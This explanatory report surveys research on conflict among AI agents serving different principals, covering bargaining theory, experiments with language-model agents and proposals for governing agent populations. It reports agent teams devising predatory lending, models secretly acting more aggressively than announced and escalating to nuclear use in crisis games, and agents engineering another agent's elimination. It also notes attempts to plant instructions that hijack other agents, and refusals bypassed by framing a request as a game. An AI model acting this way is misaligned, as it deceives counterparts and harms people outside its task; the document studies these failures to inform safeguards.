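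By this standard, the war in the first prize example might count as endorsed. If B's agent asked whether to offer 30, B might well say yes, since that offer is worth 40 on average and the safe one only 30. B may regret the gamble when war comes, but that doesn't make it a bad gamble. Asking first would prevent the war only if B disliked risk enough to prefer the safe offer, or cared about what happened to A.

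Aligned agents get into a conflict their principals would not endorse only if two things go wrong. First, the agents lack some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their principals want in such situations. Second, consulting the principals fails to prevent the conflict. An agent may misjudge how bad its principal would find a particular war, or how the principal would want to approach a hard bargain, such as whether to insist on a fair share or accept a poor deal for the sake of peace.

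Consultation may fail because it comes too late. If developers have built agents that can't prove their intentions or make binding promises, a principal who learns of the danger during a crisis can't add those abilities in time. Consultation also comes too late if an agent has made an irrevocable threat before anyone realised how dangerous it was.

The principal's answer may also be unreliable. An agent that has advised a government for years could have distorted its leaders' views without meaning to. The leaders might then approve a threat they would have rejected if they had thought it through independently. In the worst case, a catastrophe has left nobody able to answer, and the agent acts on a mistaken idea of what its principals wanted.

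These cases show that consultation can fail, but not that it usually does. Consultation should stop many conflicts that start from a simple misunderstanding, especially if agents avoid irreversible steps while they wait for a reply. It would help less if an agent's owners had told it not to wait, as the company boards in Critch's story did by cutting back their meetings.

A further objection is that people could leave the whole problem to aligned AI assistants, which might do the necessary research much faster. The centre accepts much of this and recommends postponing questions that can wait. But people can't postpone developing guidance on how to use those assistants without letting them commit to something disastrous early on. Clifton proposes an "overseer's manual" on which kinds of reasoning about commitments people should encourage or discourage in their AI.

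Training can also make an agent more willing to fight than its principal is. If developers reward agents for beating their opponents instead of for doing well, an agent can gain by harming its rival even when it also harms itself. Such spite narrows the bargaining range, because the other side's losses partly make up for the agent's own. This is a failure of alignment, and developers could reduce it by not rewarding relative success. Researchers could look for such tendencies in simulated crises between language models.

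### Whether developers must agree in advance

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that developers may need to solve part of the problem before their systems meet. He compares it with the Cuban missile crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both would have considered it a catastrophe. He doubts that superintelligent leaders would certainly have avoided the crisis, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which of several reasonable settlements to choose.

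Suppose one system considers an offer fair if it maximises the total benefit, while another insists on equal shares. Each may have good reasons to refuse offers it considers unfair, since an agent that accepted anything would be easy to exploit. If they negotiate over territory that is worth more to one than to the other, both can be fully loyal and still reject each other's proposals. They may also start with different assumptions about how often threats are bluffs, so one makes a threat it considers credible and the other ignores it.

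Separate development makes this more likely, because a system learns to deal with partners like those it met in training. Torges compares this to experiments in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western students were usually 42–48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Other studies suggest that people cooperate less across cultures than within them, though he considers this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could produce the same result.

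If the systems tried to agree on a common standard of fairness when they met, they would face another bargaining problem, because each standard would favour one side. Choosing a method for picking the standard would raise the same problem. Torges describes these as incompatibility problems "all the way down".

Developers may find it easier to agree on a standard before their systems exist, because they can't easily tell which one will favour them but can see that any common standard is better than a war. They could agree on compatible training methods, on rules for high-stakes negotiations or on building one joint system.

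Even with this advantage, an agreement isn't certain. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to the leader's standard. In a close race, each may commit to a standard before seeing the other's choice, and each may hold out for the one it prefers.

According to Torges, optimists answer that sufficiently advanced agents will be reasonable. They will look for principles that both can accept, and settle on a compromise without first committing to incompatible principles. He replies that training isn't guaranteed to produce this kind of reasoning. Agents may also have fixed their ideas of fairness before they could question them.

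The optimists have a stronger case than this reply suggests. People often settle disputes without agreeing on what fairness requires, because a slightly unfair deal is much better than a fight. Agents could do the same, and the regress would stop as soon as one of them preferred an imperfect procedure to further argument. But an agent that has bound itself to reject unfair offers may be unable to compromise.

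Developers could test for this before deployment. Torges suggests tournaments in which different companies' systems bargain, to expose incompatible habits while the stakes are low. Even developers who had never thought about fairness standards would notice their systems repeatedly failing to reach a deal, and could adjust them until they reached one.

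## What experiments with language-model agents show

The games in the last three sections assume that players consistently pursue their payoffs, but language models may not. Researchers have therefore put groups of models into similar situations to see whether agents that behave well alone do harm together, and whether changing the environment changes the result when the models stay the same.

### Well-behaved agents in a team

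*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 jobs were done by single agents and by teams of agents running on the same model. Ten were requests to a consulting firm, based on cases in which US federal agencies had accused companies of breaking the law, and two were software projects. In every job, the business goal conflicted with somebody's welfare. For example, a program that recommended news articles got more views if it recommended misinformation.

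In one of the consulting jobs, a regional bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

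The same pattern held on average across the 12 jobs, with 15 runs of each consulting job and 50 of each software job. Another language model graded the ethics of the consulting proposals, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Teams' proposals scored 2.92 points lower than single agents' on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of that gap could reflect the grader rewarding refusals or cautious wording, but it was still 2.27 points when the researchers left out the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average of 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

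Transcripts suggest that the teams went wrong partly because a manager agent split the job into parts, and agents that had only to search the web or project revenue rarely thought about who might get hurt. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but other agents ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news project, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation, and the colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself. Adding reviewers was not enough to close the gap.

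The result depends heavily on the model. In the consulting jobs, teams scored 0.48 lower than single agents on ethics with Opus 4.1, but only 0.05 lower with the newer Opus 4.5. The gap also almost disappeared in the other software job, deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In the news project, however, Opus 4.5 raised the scores of single agents and teams equally, so the gap of 0.14 remained. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, while the two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Team structure mattered much less than the model, and no structure had a large effect across 90 designs for the consulting firm, with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command.

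This is good evidence that a safety test of one agent doesn't show that a team is safe, but it does not test conflict between principals, because each team served one client and all its members worked towards the same goal. Shen and colleagues also use "aligned" to mean following the developer's rules. If it means serving the principal, the team that helped the bank make money was arguably more aligned than the agent that refused. The borrowers lost out, and they had no agent representing them.

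### Agents that compete for points

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the argument about loyal agents. Six models played four games in every combination, and each was told to maximise its own points. A model that follows this instruction acts like the loyal agent of a principal who cares only about its points.

The first two games were the prisoner's dilemma and a small traveller's dilemma with prices from $2 to $5. The third was a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them. In the fourth, three players each decide whether to pay for something that benefits all of them.

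The researchers rescaled the points so that 0 is what players get if everyone acts selfishly and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The average score was 0.07. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash nearly always made the selfish choice. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It averaged −0.13, less than it would have scored if everyone had been selfish.

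In these games the models did what they were told, and nearly everyone ended up with far less than was available, as the argument predicts. The researchers chose the games because selfish play goes badly in them, so the results don't show how often such situations arise.

A shared resource creates a similar problem that unfolds over time. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, uses the term "artificial commons" for resources that many AI agents draw on, such as computing power, public databases and open-source code. The paper sets out a research agenda and contains no new experiments. For results, researchers still turn to GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river.

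Under the rules in *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds at most 100 units of fish. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. The lake collapses if its stock falls below 5 units.

Suppose there are five agents. If each takes 10 units per round, the 50 left always grow back to 100, and each agent gets 120 over the run. If each takes 20 in the first round, the lake is empty and each gets only 20. But if just one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, the lake recovers to only 80. To restore it to 100, the group has to take 20 fewer units in the next round. If they share that reduction equally, each gives up 4, so the greedy agent gains 10 and loses 4.

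*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource, and that most failures came from not thinking through the long-term consequences. This weakens GovSim as evidence for the argument. The agents are instructed to maximise their long-run harvest, so those that empty the lake at once have partly failed at their own task. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models survived more often. This also suggests that some failures came from a lack of ability.

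*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes, in summarizing later experiments, that stronger reasoning does not reliably bring cooperation. This fits the structure of the games. Better planning helps agents preserve a lake when that depends on thinking ahead, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, clear thinking leads to the selfish choice.

The newer studies based on GovSim are hard to compare with the original because they change more than the models. *Theory of Scene* leaves out the discussion between rounds and an optional hint that tells each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it plans to take. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the discussion but varies the relationships among teams of three or five agents, with models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. All the agents in a team run on the same model, so none can dominate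 because it is more capable. The elected-leadership study adds leaders whom the agents vote for. A better score in any of these studies could therefore come from a better model or from an easier version of the game.

### The same models under different rules

*CoopEval* avoids this difficulty because it keeps the models and games fixed and adds one arrangement at a time. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of playing together again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see the new partner's record. The other two arrangements are mediators and contracts, which the models propose and then vote on.

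In the study's prisoner's dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. Suppose they sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

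A mediator achieves the same result without transferring any points between players. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both let it decide for them, but will defect for a player who is the only one to delegate. If one player has delegated, the other gets 2 points by also delegating and at most 1 by not doing so.

Tewolde and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the six models achieved. They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

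| Arrangement | Share of possible gain | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, including past partners' records** | 23% | Not measured |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | Not measured |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows that without any arrangement, competition drives out GPT-4o because it is too cooperative. With repetition, a mediator or contracts, the models that handle cooperation badly decline instead. Pressure to earn more can therefore destroy or strengthen cooperation, depending on the rules.

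Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can in principle support full cooperation between rational players, although their strongest result for reputation requires the fuller version of the records. It also remains stable under each arrangement for everyone to act selfishly. The differences in the table therefore come largely from how well the models used the arrangements. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that handing its decision to the mediator was best, but then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". With reputation, the models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

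Contracts produced the most total gain, but some models gained much more than others. The version of Gemini 3 Flash that answers without written reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated. GPT-4o averaged 0.45, and Claude, which was sometimes too generous, averaged 0.56. A user who chose a lower-scoring model could have done poorly even though the group as a whole did well.

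*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) shows that a rule can also make outcomes much worse. In its experiment, three agents each hold some resources and decide how much to contribute to a common fund. If the fund falls short of its target, a rule determines which agents the game eliminates and when. Chen tested five rules on seven groups of agents, each group using a different model, in 33,924 games. In every group, the average share of agents eliminated was 22 to 58 percentage points higher under the worst rule than under the best.

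Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents have 11 between them, so they could reach the target without the third. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, they can contribute nothing at first and let that agent be eliminated. Some models' written explanations described this plan. Across the seven groups, this rule eliminated a poorest agent in 30% to 87% of games.

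Under another rule, no agent is eliminated until the last round, when all of them are if the fund is still short, so agents can no longer push the loss onto each other. Five of the seven groups lost almost no agents, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents. It did best when the rule eliminated the richest agent, losing 9%, but that was the worst rule for four other models. A rule that works for one model may therefore need retesting when an operator switches to another model.

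The wording affected the outcome even when the payoffs were the same. With GPT-5.1, the targeted agent was eliminated in 81% of games when the text said who would bear the loss, compared with 22% when it did not. Chen rightly treats this as evidence that naming the victim causes the targeting, but hiding the name also withholds information that an agent needs to exploit the rule. When the game continued for several rounds, the agents worked out the hidden rule by watching who was eliminated, and hiding the name stopped protecting the victim.

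Reputation can also work much better than it did in *CoopEval*. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 once agents could cut their links to those who cheated. In *CoopEval*, partners were assigned at random, so an agent could learn that its next partner was a cheat but could not avoid it. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but reputation probably has more effect when agents can avoid known cheats.

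Punishing agents that don't contribute creates a second dilemma on top of the one over contributing, because each agent benefits from the punishment but earns more if others pay for it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment called SanctSim, in which agents could give up some of their own earnings to punish non-contributors. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to avoid paying for punishment and contributed less. Both they and their groups earned less as a result.

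Rules alone may be unable to close some gaps. According to *Formal Mechanisms*, Huang and colleagues proved in 2026 that no mechanism can always bring selfish players to the best joint outcome if their contracts can't cover every situation. Agents that also cared about the group could close the gap. Huang and colleagues created such agents by instructing them to maximise the group's welfare. But as with the two impartial cars, an owner might prefer an agent that cared only about the owner.

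### Trading for real people

All of these agents were playing for points, whereas Anthropic's office market involved real belongings. Trading there went smoothly even though buyers and sellers wanted different prices. People rated the fairness of individual deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). In a survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

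The experiment varied the agents but not the market's rules. In two of its four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. For items that sold more than once across the four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

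The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Fairness ratings were almost identical. This makes peace look easier than it may be, because people who can't tell they are losing have no reason to object or to demand a better agent or better rules.

An office is also an unusually friendly place to trade. The traders were volunteers who had each received $100 to spend, and anyone who refused to hand over a bike would have had to explain it to a colleague. The experiment shows that loyal agents with opposed interests can trade peacefully under good conditions, many of which strangers trading online would lack.

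Researchers can test harsher markets in simulation, where no real person loses money. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment with synthetic customers and businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, negotiate and pay, and researchers can measure how much the two sides gain and how easily one agent can manipulate another.

### Simulated nuclear crises

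In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, who cannot walk away as easily as trading partners can. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

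At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, where neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced hostilities after only 25% of nuclear actions.

These results are alarming, but every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a compromise that left both countries better off than a war could not count as success for both. In the bargaining problem that Fearon described, both sides would rather settle than fight. Payne's game largely removes that shared interest, so it is better evidence of how models fight than of whether loyal agents would fail to reach a settlement that their principals wanted.

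The announcements do relate to the earlier discussion of private information. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it. Trust did not reliably bring peace either. Two copies of Claude that considered each other highly credible reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

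GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. A developer who tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was too cautious to be dangerous.

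This comparison is less clean than those in *CoopEval* because the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as one about the survival of a regime and another about the fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to isolate the deadline's effect completely, but considers the deadline the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently across stories. However, GPT-5.2's record is based on 12 games against other models, so the stories could still explain much of the difference.

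The simulation also contained an accident rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because this rule escalated a very severe action it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

### How far the results carry over

The prompts in Payne's games encouraged aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and a scenario could include a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about results from games. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic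 game. A model that launches missiles in a game may therefore refuse to recommend a launch to a government.

That is only partly reassuring, since anyone who wants such advice could also call the situation a game. But it shows that researchers need to vary the wording systematically. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does this for its questions about escalation. It presents each scenario once in plain form and twice with extra sentences, which state that the country's survival is at stake and mention a nuclear strike as an option. Any difference in the answers then comes from those sentences, though not necessarily from just one of them.

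Models may also recognise the game. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues think may be because it appears often in the training data. But recognition can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the models also defected in less familiar games and changed their behaviour when the rules changed. A memorised answer would be of limited use in Chen's fund, which is an unusual game, although the volunteer's dilemma it is based on is well known.

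Another difficulty is that the payoffs in these games are small and the points are supposed to include everything that matters, while real principals also care about their reputation, the law and often the other side. An agent that sacrifices a fictional player for a few points may not do the same to a real customer. *CoopEval*'s result for contracts depends on payments that both sides value equally and that always arrive. Outside the game, somebody would have to collect the money and decide whether a player had defected.

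These agents also may not have been aligned. Following an instruction to collect points is weak evidence of alignment, since the user who gave it might be horrified by how the agent carried it out. Cooperation is just as hard to interpret. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) explains that a model may cooperate because it expects to benefit or because it values what happens to others. The paper recommends experiments in which the two motives lead to different choices, because a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted. For instance, if a model keeps cooperating when nobody can reward or punish it, self-interest becomes a less likely explanation.

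This doubt matters less than it might seem for the argument about loyal agents. In *CoopEval*, a perfectly obedient agent would also have made the selfish choice in the plain prisoner's dilemma, so better obedience would not have helped the players, but a contract did. In GovSim and Payne's crises, however, poor planning, misjudged opponents and the models' trained habits are mixed up with the incentives, so it is hard to say how much a more faithful or more capable agent would have changed the outcomes.

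The findings may also soon be out of date. The newest models that Shen, Tewolde, Chen, Payne and their colleagues tested came out in late 2025, and the move from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 removed most of the team effect in two of three settings. The dependence on rules is likely to last longer, because it appeared in models from several companies and follows from incentives that remain when the models improve. It is less certain which rule works best, since Chen found that this varied by model.

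The experiments support both parts of the argument on a small scale. Obedient agents can leave one another's principals worse off, and new rules can undo much of the harm without replacing the models. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in real use. An experiment would come closer if it combined real owners, as in Anthropic's market, with changing rules, as in *CoopEval*, and if the owners had something to lose and no reason to be nice to each other.

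## Rules and infrastructure for populations of agents

Researchers can easily change the rules of a laboratory game, but rules for real transactions need supporting systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that shape how agents interact with each other and the world. The paper compares this to road safety, which depends on traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras as well as driver training.

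### What can go wrong in a population

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two cars with identical payoffs choose the same road. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people don't want them to, for example as competing sellers.

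They also describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Suppose Rowan and Celine are now strangers in an online market where millions of agents trade. Each factor could spoil their sale or harm the wider market.

| Risk factor | What could happen | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Celine's agent knows that the brakes are worn and Rowan's does not | Claims that an outsider has checked |
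| **Network effects** | One agent's false report about Celine spreads through the market | Records that trace a message to its source |
| **Selection pressures** | Users switch to agents that get good prices by cheating | Liability, which makes cheating expensive |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents react to each other's prices until the market swings wildly | Delays and automatic pauses |
| **Commitment and trust** | Neither side is willing to send first | Enforceable agreements |
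| **Emergent agency** | Agents that are harmless separately gain control of the supply of bikes together | Monitoring of the whole market |
| **Multi-agent security** | One swindler runs a thousand fake buyers | Identity checks |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the taxonomy in February 2025, acknowledged that most of these dangerous dynamics had not yet emerged.

Who can apply a remedy depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may accept common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do, or agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. Most of the remedies are easiest to apply in a marketplace, because its operator can refuse entry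 to anyone who rejects the rules.

### Identity

Before Rowan's agent pays $65 to a stranger, it needs some assurance that a person can be held responsible for the sale. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding: checking somebody's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The marketplace could check Celine's documents once and give her agent a credential that other agents can verify. Rowan's agent would learn only that the seller's agent was linked to an identifiable person. If the bike never arrived, the marketplace could give Celine's name to a court.

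Without such a link, a cheat can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. One person can also pretend to be many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

Celine may run several agents, so it also helps to know which one is causing trouble. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes an agent that recommends films and products across many services and starts to malfunction while its user isn't watching. A service that blocks the agent can't stop it from disrupting other services. If the agent had to show the same ID everywhere, those services could recognise it.

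Payment companies have already implemented part of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time, according to Reid and colleagues. These systems cover only payments, and agents can do a lot of harm in other ways.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a broader approach. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a draft project for the institute. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would adapt existing standards, including OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account. That would save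 time, but Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token works for one service and doesn't identify an agent to other agents. Rowan's agent could use one to log in to the marketplace, but would need something else to identify itself to Celine's agent.

### Records of what agents did

Even when both owners are known, they may disagree about what happened. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Similarly, Rowan might lower the agent's limit from $100 to $50 and still pay $65.

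Rowan's records would show the change, while Celine's would show only that her offer had been accepted. Neither could be sure the other hadn't altered their records afterwards. Reid and colleagues suggest that each side sign the record of its own agent's actions with a cryptographic key and add it to a shared log that reveals later changes. A mediator could then see that Rowan lowered the limit before the deal and that Celine's agent had no way to know. A signature prevents the signer from disowning a record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

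Good records help settle a dispute, but avoiding one is better. Rowan's agent could check its limit again just before buying, and both agents could restate the terms so their owners had a chance to object.

Companies already log what their own agents do, but joining those logs across companies is harder. NIST (2026) asked for comments on auditing and on how to stop parties from denying their agents' actions, and received over 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the draft, is due to discuss the next steps in November 2026 (*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026), so this work has not yet produced a finished standard.

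### Agreements that both sides can enforce

An escrow service can remove the dilemma from the sale by post. It holds Rowan's $65, tells Celine to send the bike, and pays her when the carrier confirms delivery. If the bike doesn't arrive, Rowan gets the money back. Leaving aside the service's fee, each of them now gets 1 from a successful trade and 0 from a failed one, so neither can gain by cheating.

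A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments when certain conditions hold, could do the same without a company in the middle. But the program can't detect whether the bike has worn brakes. Chan and colleagues consider this the main limitation of smart contracts, since many agreements depend on facts that somebody outside the blockchain has to report. If that person is dishonest or careless, even a correctly written contract could pay the wrong person.

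Agents will sometimes make binding deals by mistake, so Reid and colleagues also recommend a cooling-off period. Rowan might have a day to cancel. But Celine couldn't sell the bike to anyone else during that day, and Rowan would have less reason to supervise the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay an insurance premium or part of the loss, so that they still have a financial reason to be careful.

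Enforceable agreements can also help agents pay for better rules. In the earlier car example, a toll was worth 1 per trip to each passenger but cost 1.5 to run, so neither passenger would pay for it alone. Each could instead pledge 0.75 on condition that the other did the same. Both would then gain 0.25, whereas if either refused, there would be no toll and neither would gain. Economists call this an assurance contract, and the fundraising site Kickstarter works similarly.

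Escrow companies, smart contracts and Kickstarter existed before AI agents. The experiments with contracts suggest that language models can use such tools, but someone still has to connect the agents to them and decide which agent promises a court should enforce.

### Liability for harm to outsiders

An escrow service protects only the buyer and the seller. Suppose Rowan's agent reserves twenty bikes to bargain harder with Celine, then cancels the other nineteen. If each of those sellers loses $10 by turning other buyers away, the tactic costs them $190. Rowan may save only $20 but still comes out ahead, unless the law makes someone on Rowan's side pay for the damage.

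It isn't obvious who that should be. Rowan may not have known about the reservations, the agent's developer may have trained it to bargain this way, and the marketplace allowed free cancellation. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt looks for guidance in agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. These rules cover how much discretion an agent has, when it may delegate work, what it must tell its principal and how loyal it must be. They would help with an instruction such as "turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform", which leaves open what the agent may do to make the money.

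Agency law has limits here, though. The legal definition that Kolt quotes describes one person agreeing to act for another, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of keeping agents honest will work, because AI agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. The threat of losing a job, which may make an employee behave well, may have no effect on a program.

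The nineteen sellers need a rule about harm to outsiders, because a test of loyalty would also fail to protect them if Rowan's agent served Rowan perfectly. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support liability, visibility into what agents do, and inclusivity in how people govern them.

Liability is hardest to assign when no single agent causes the harm. If ten thousand agents each reserve two bikes, genuine buyers may find nothing for sale, even though one agent doing this would go unnoticed. Hammond and colleagues list liability in such cases as an open problem for lawyers and ethicists. An insurance fund that every user paid into could compensate the victims without tracing each loss to an agent. To discourage the behaviour as well, the fund would have to charge users more if their agents often reserved and cancelled.

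### Limits on speed and scale

Agents can also disrupt a market without breaking any rule. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents that shop for insurance or energy. When one company lowers its price slightly, a huge number of agents switch to it at once. The company raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all move to the next cheapest company. Each agent has found its user the best price available at that moment, but together they make prices unstable for everyone.

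One remedy is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction. If Rowan's agent agreed to buy the bike at noon, the sale might take effect at one o'clock. The delay gives companies and regulators time to react, but if every agent waits an hour, their transactions will still all take effect together. Limiting how many agents can switch at once addresses that problem more directly.

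Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Reid and colleagues propose similar limits for agents, beginning with slower service and ending with a complete pause. They would keep secret the thresholds that trigger limits on shared resources, so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them. Secrecy would also prevent honest users from predicting when their agents would have to stop.

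Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own channels to digital services. An operator could then slow down or close the agents' channel during an emergency without shutting people out. Separate channels are easier to introduce while agents still struggle with websites designed for people. Once agents use those websites well, they have less reason to accept a separate channel with stricter rules.

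### Monitoring the whole population

Neither Rowan nor Celine would notice a price cycle by looking at one sale. Similarly, most people with the weaker model in Anthropic's office market didn't realise it was getting them worse deals. A market operator who compared thousands of sales could have seen both patterns.

Researchers have begun to measure populations of agents in this way. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of servers for agents' tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Another assessment found 506 attempts on Moltbook within 72 hours to plant instructions that would take control of other agents. However, these were separate studies, and a sudden influx of agents could disrupt a market long before researchers could write a paper about it.

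Continuous monitoring would require companies to share information about their agents, which they might prefer to keep from competitors. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplaces to make sharing a condition of entry. They also propose joint tests before deployment, because a company that tests its agent alone has to guess how other companies' agents will behave.

### The 2026 memo and official guidance

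The Cooperative AI Foundation brought many of these proposals together in *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo it released in September 2026. The memo draws on a workshop of 40 experts that the foundation held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* gives its five areas for action:

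- **Identify:** standard agent IDs and registries of models, so that people can find out who is responsible.
- **Evaluate:** test environments in which agents meet other agents, to look for conflict, collusion and manipulation.
- **Monitor:** continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- **Report:** ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
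- **Incentivise:** liability, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

Reporting fills a gap that Chan and colleagues found in 2025. Several organisations collected reports of AI incidents, but nothing committed governments or companies to respond to them. These organisations also took reports only from people, even though Celine's agent might be the first to notice another agent behaving strangely.

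The memo does not list agreements between agents separately, though Chan and colleagues treat them as a central part of the infrastructure. It also leaves much of the work unassigned. A follow-up seminar, announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), addressed who should build, run and oversee these measures.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that official bodies in several countries now treat interactions between agents as a risk in their own right. In the United States, a request for information on agent security has a separate category for multi-agent threats, and NIST plans reports that continue this approach. Guidance from several national cybersecurity agencies and Singapore's framework for agentic AI warn of failures that spread from agent to agent. A research report from a Chinese standards committee adds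 the risks that conflicting agents will deadlock and that agents will overload shared resources.

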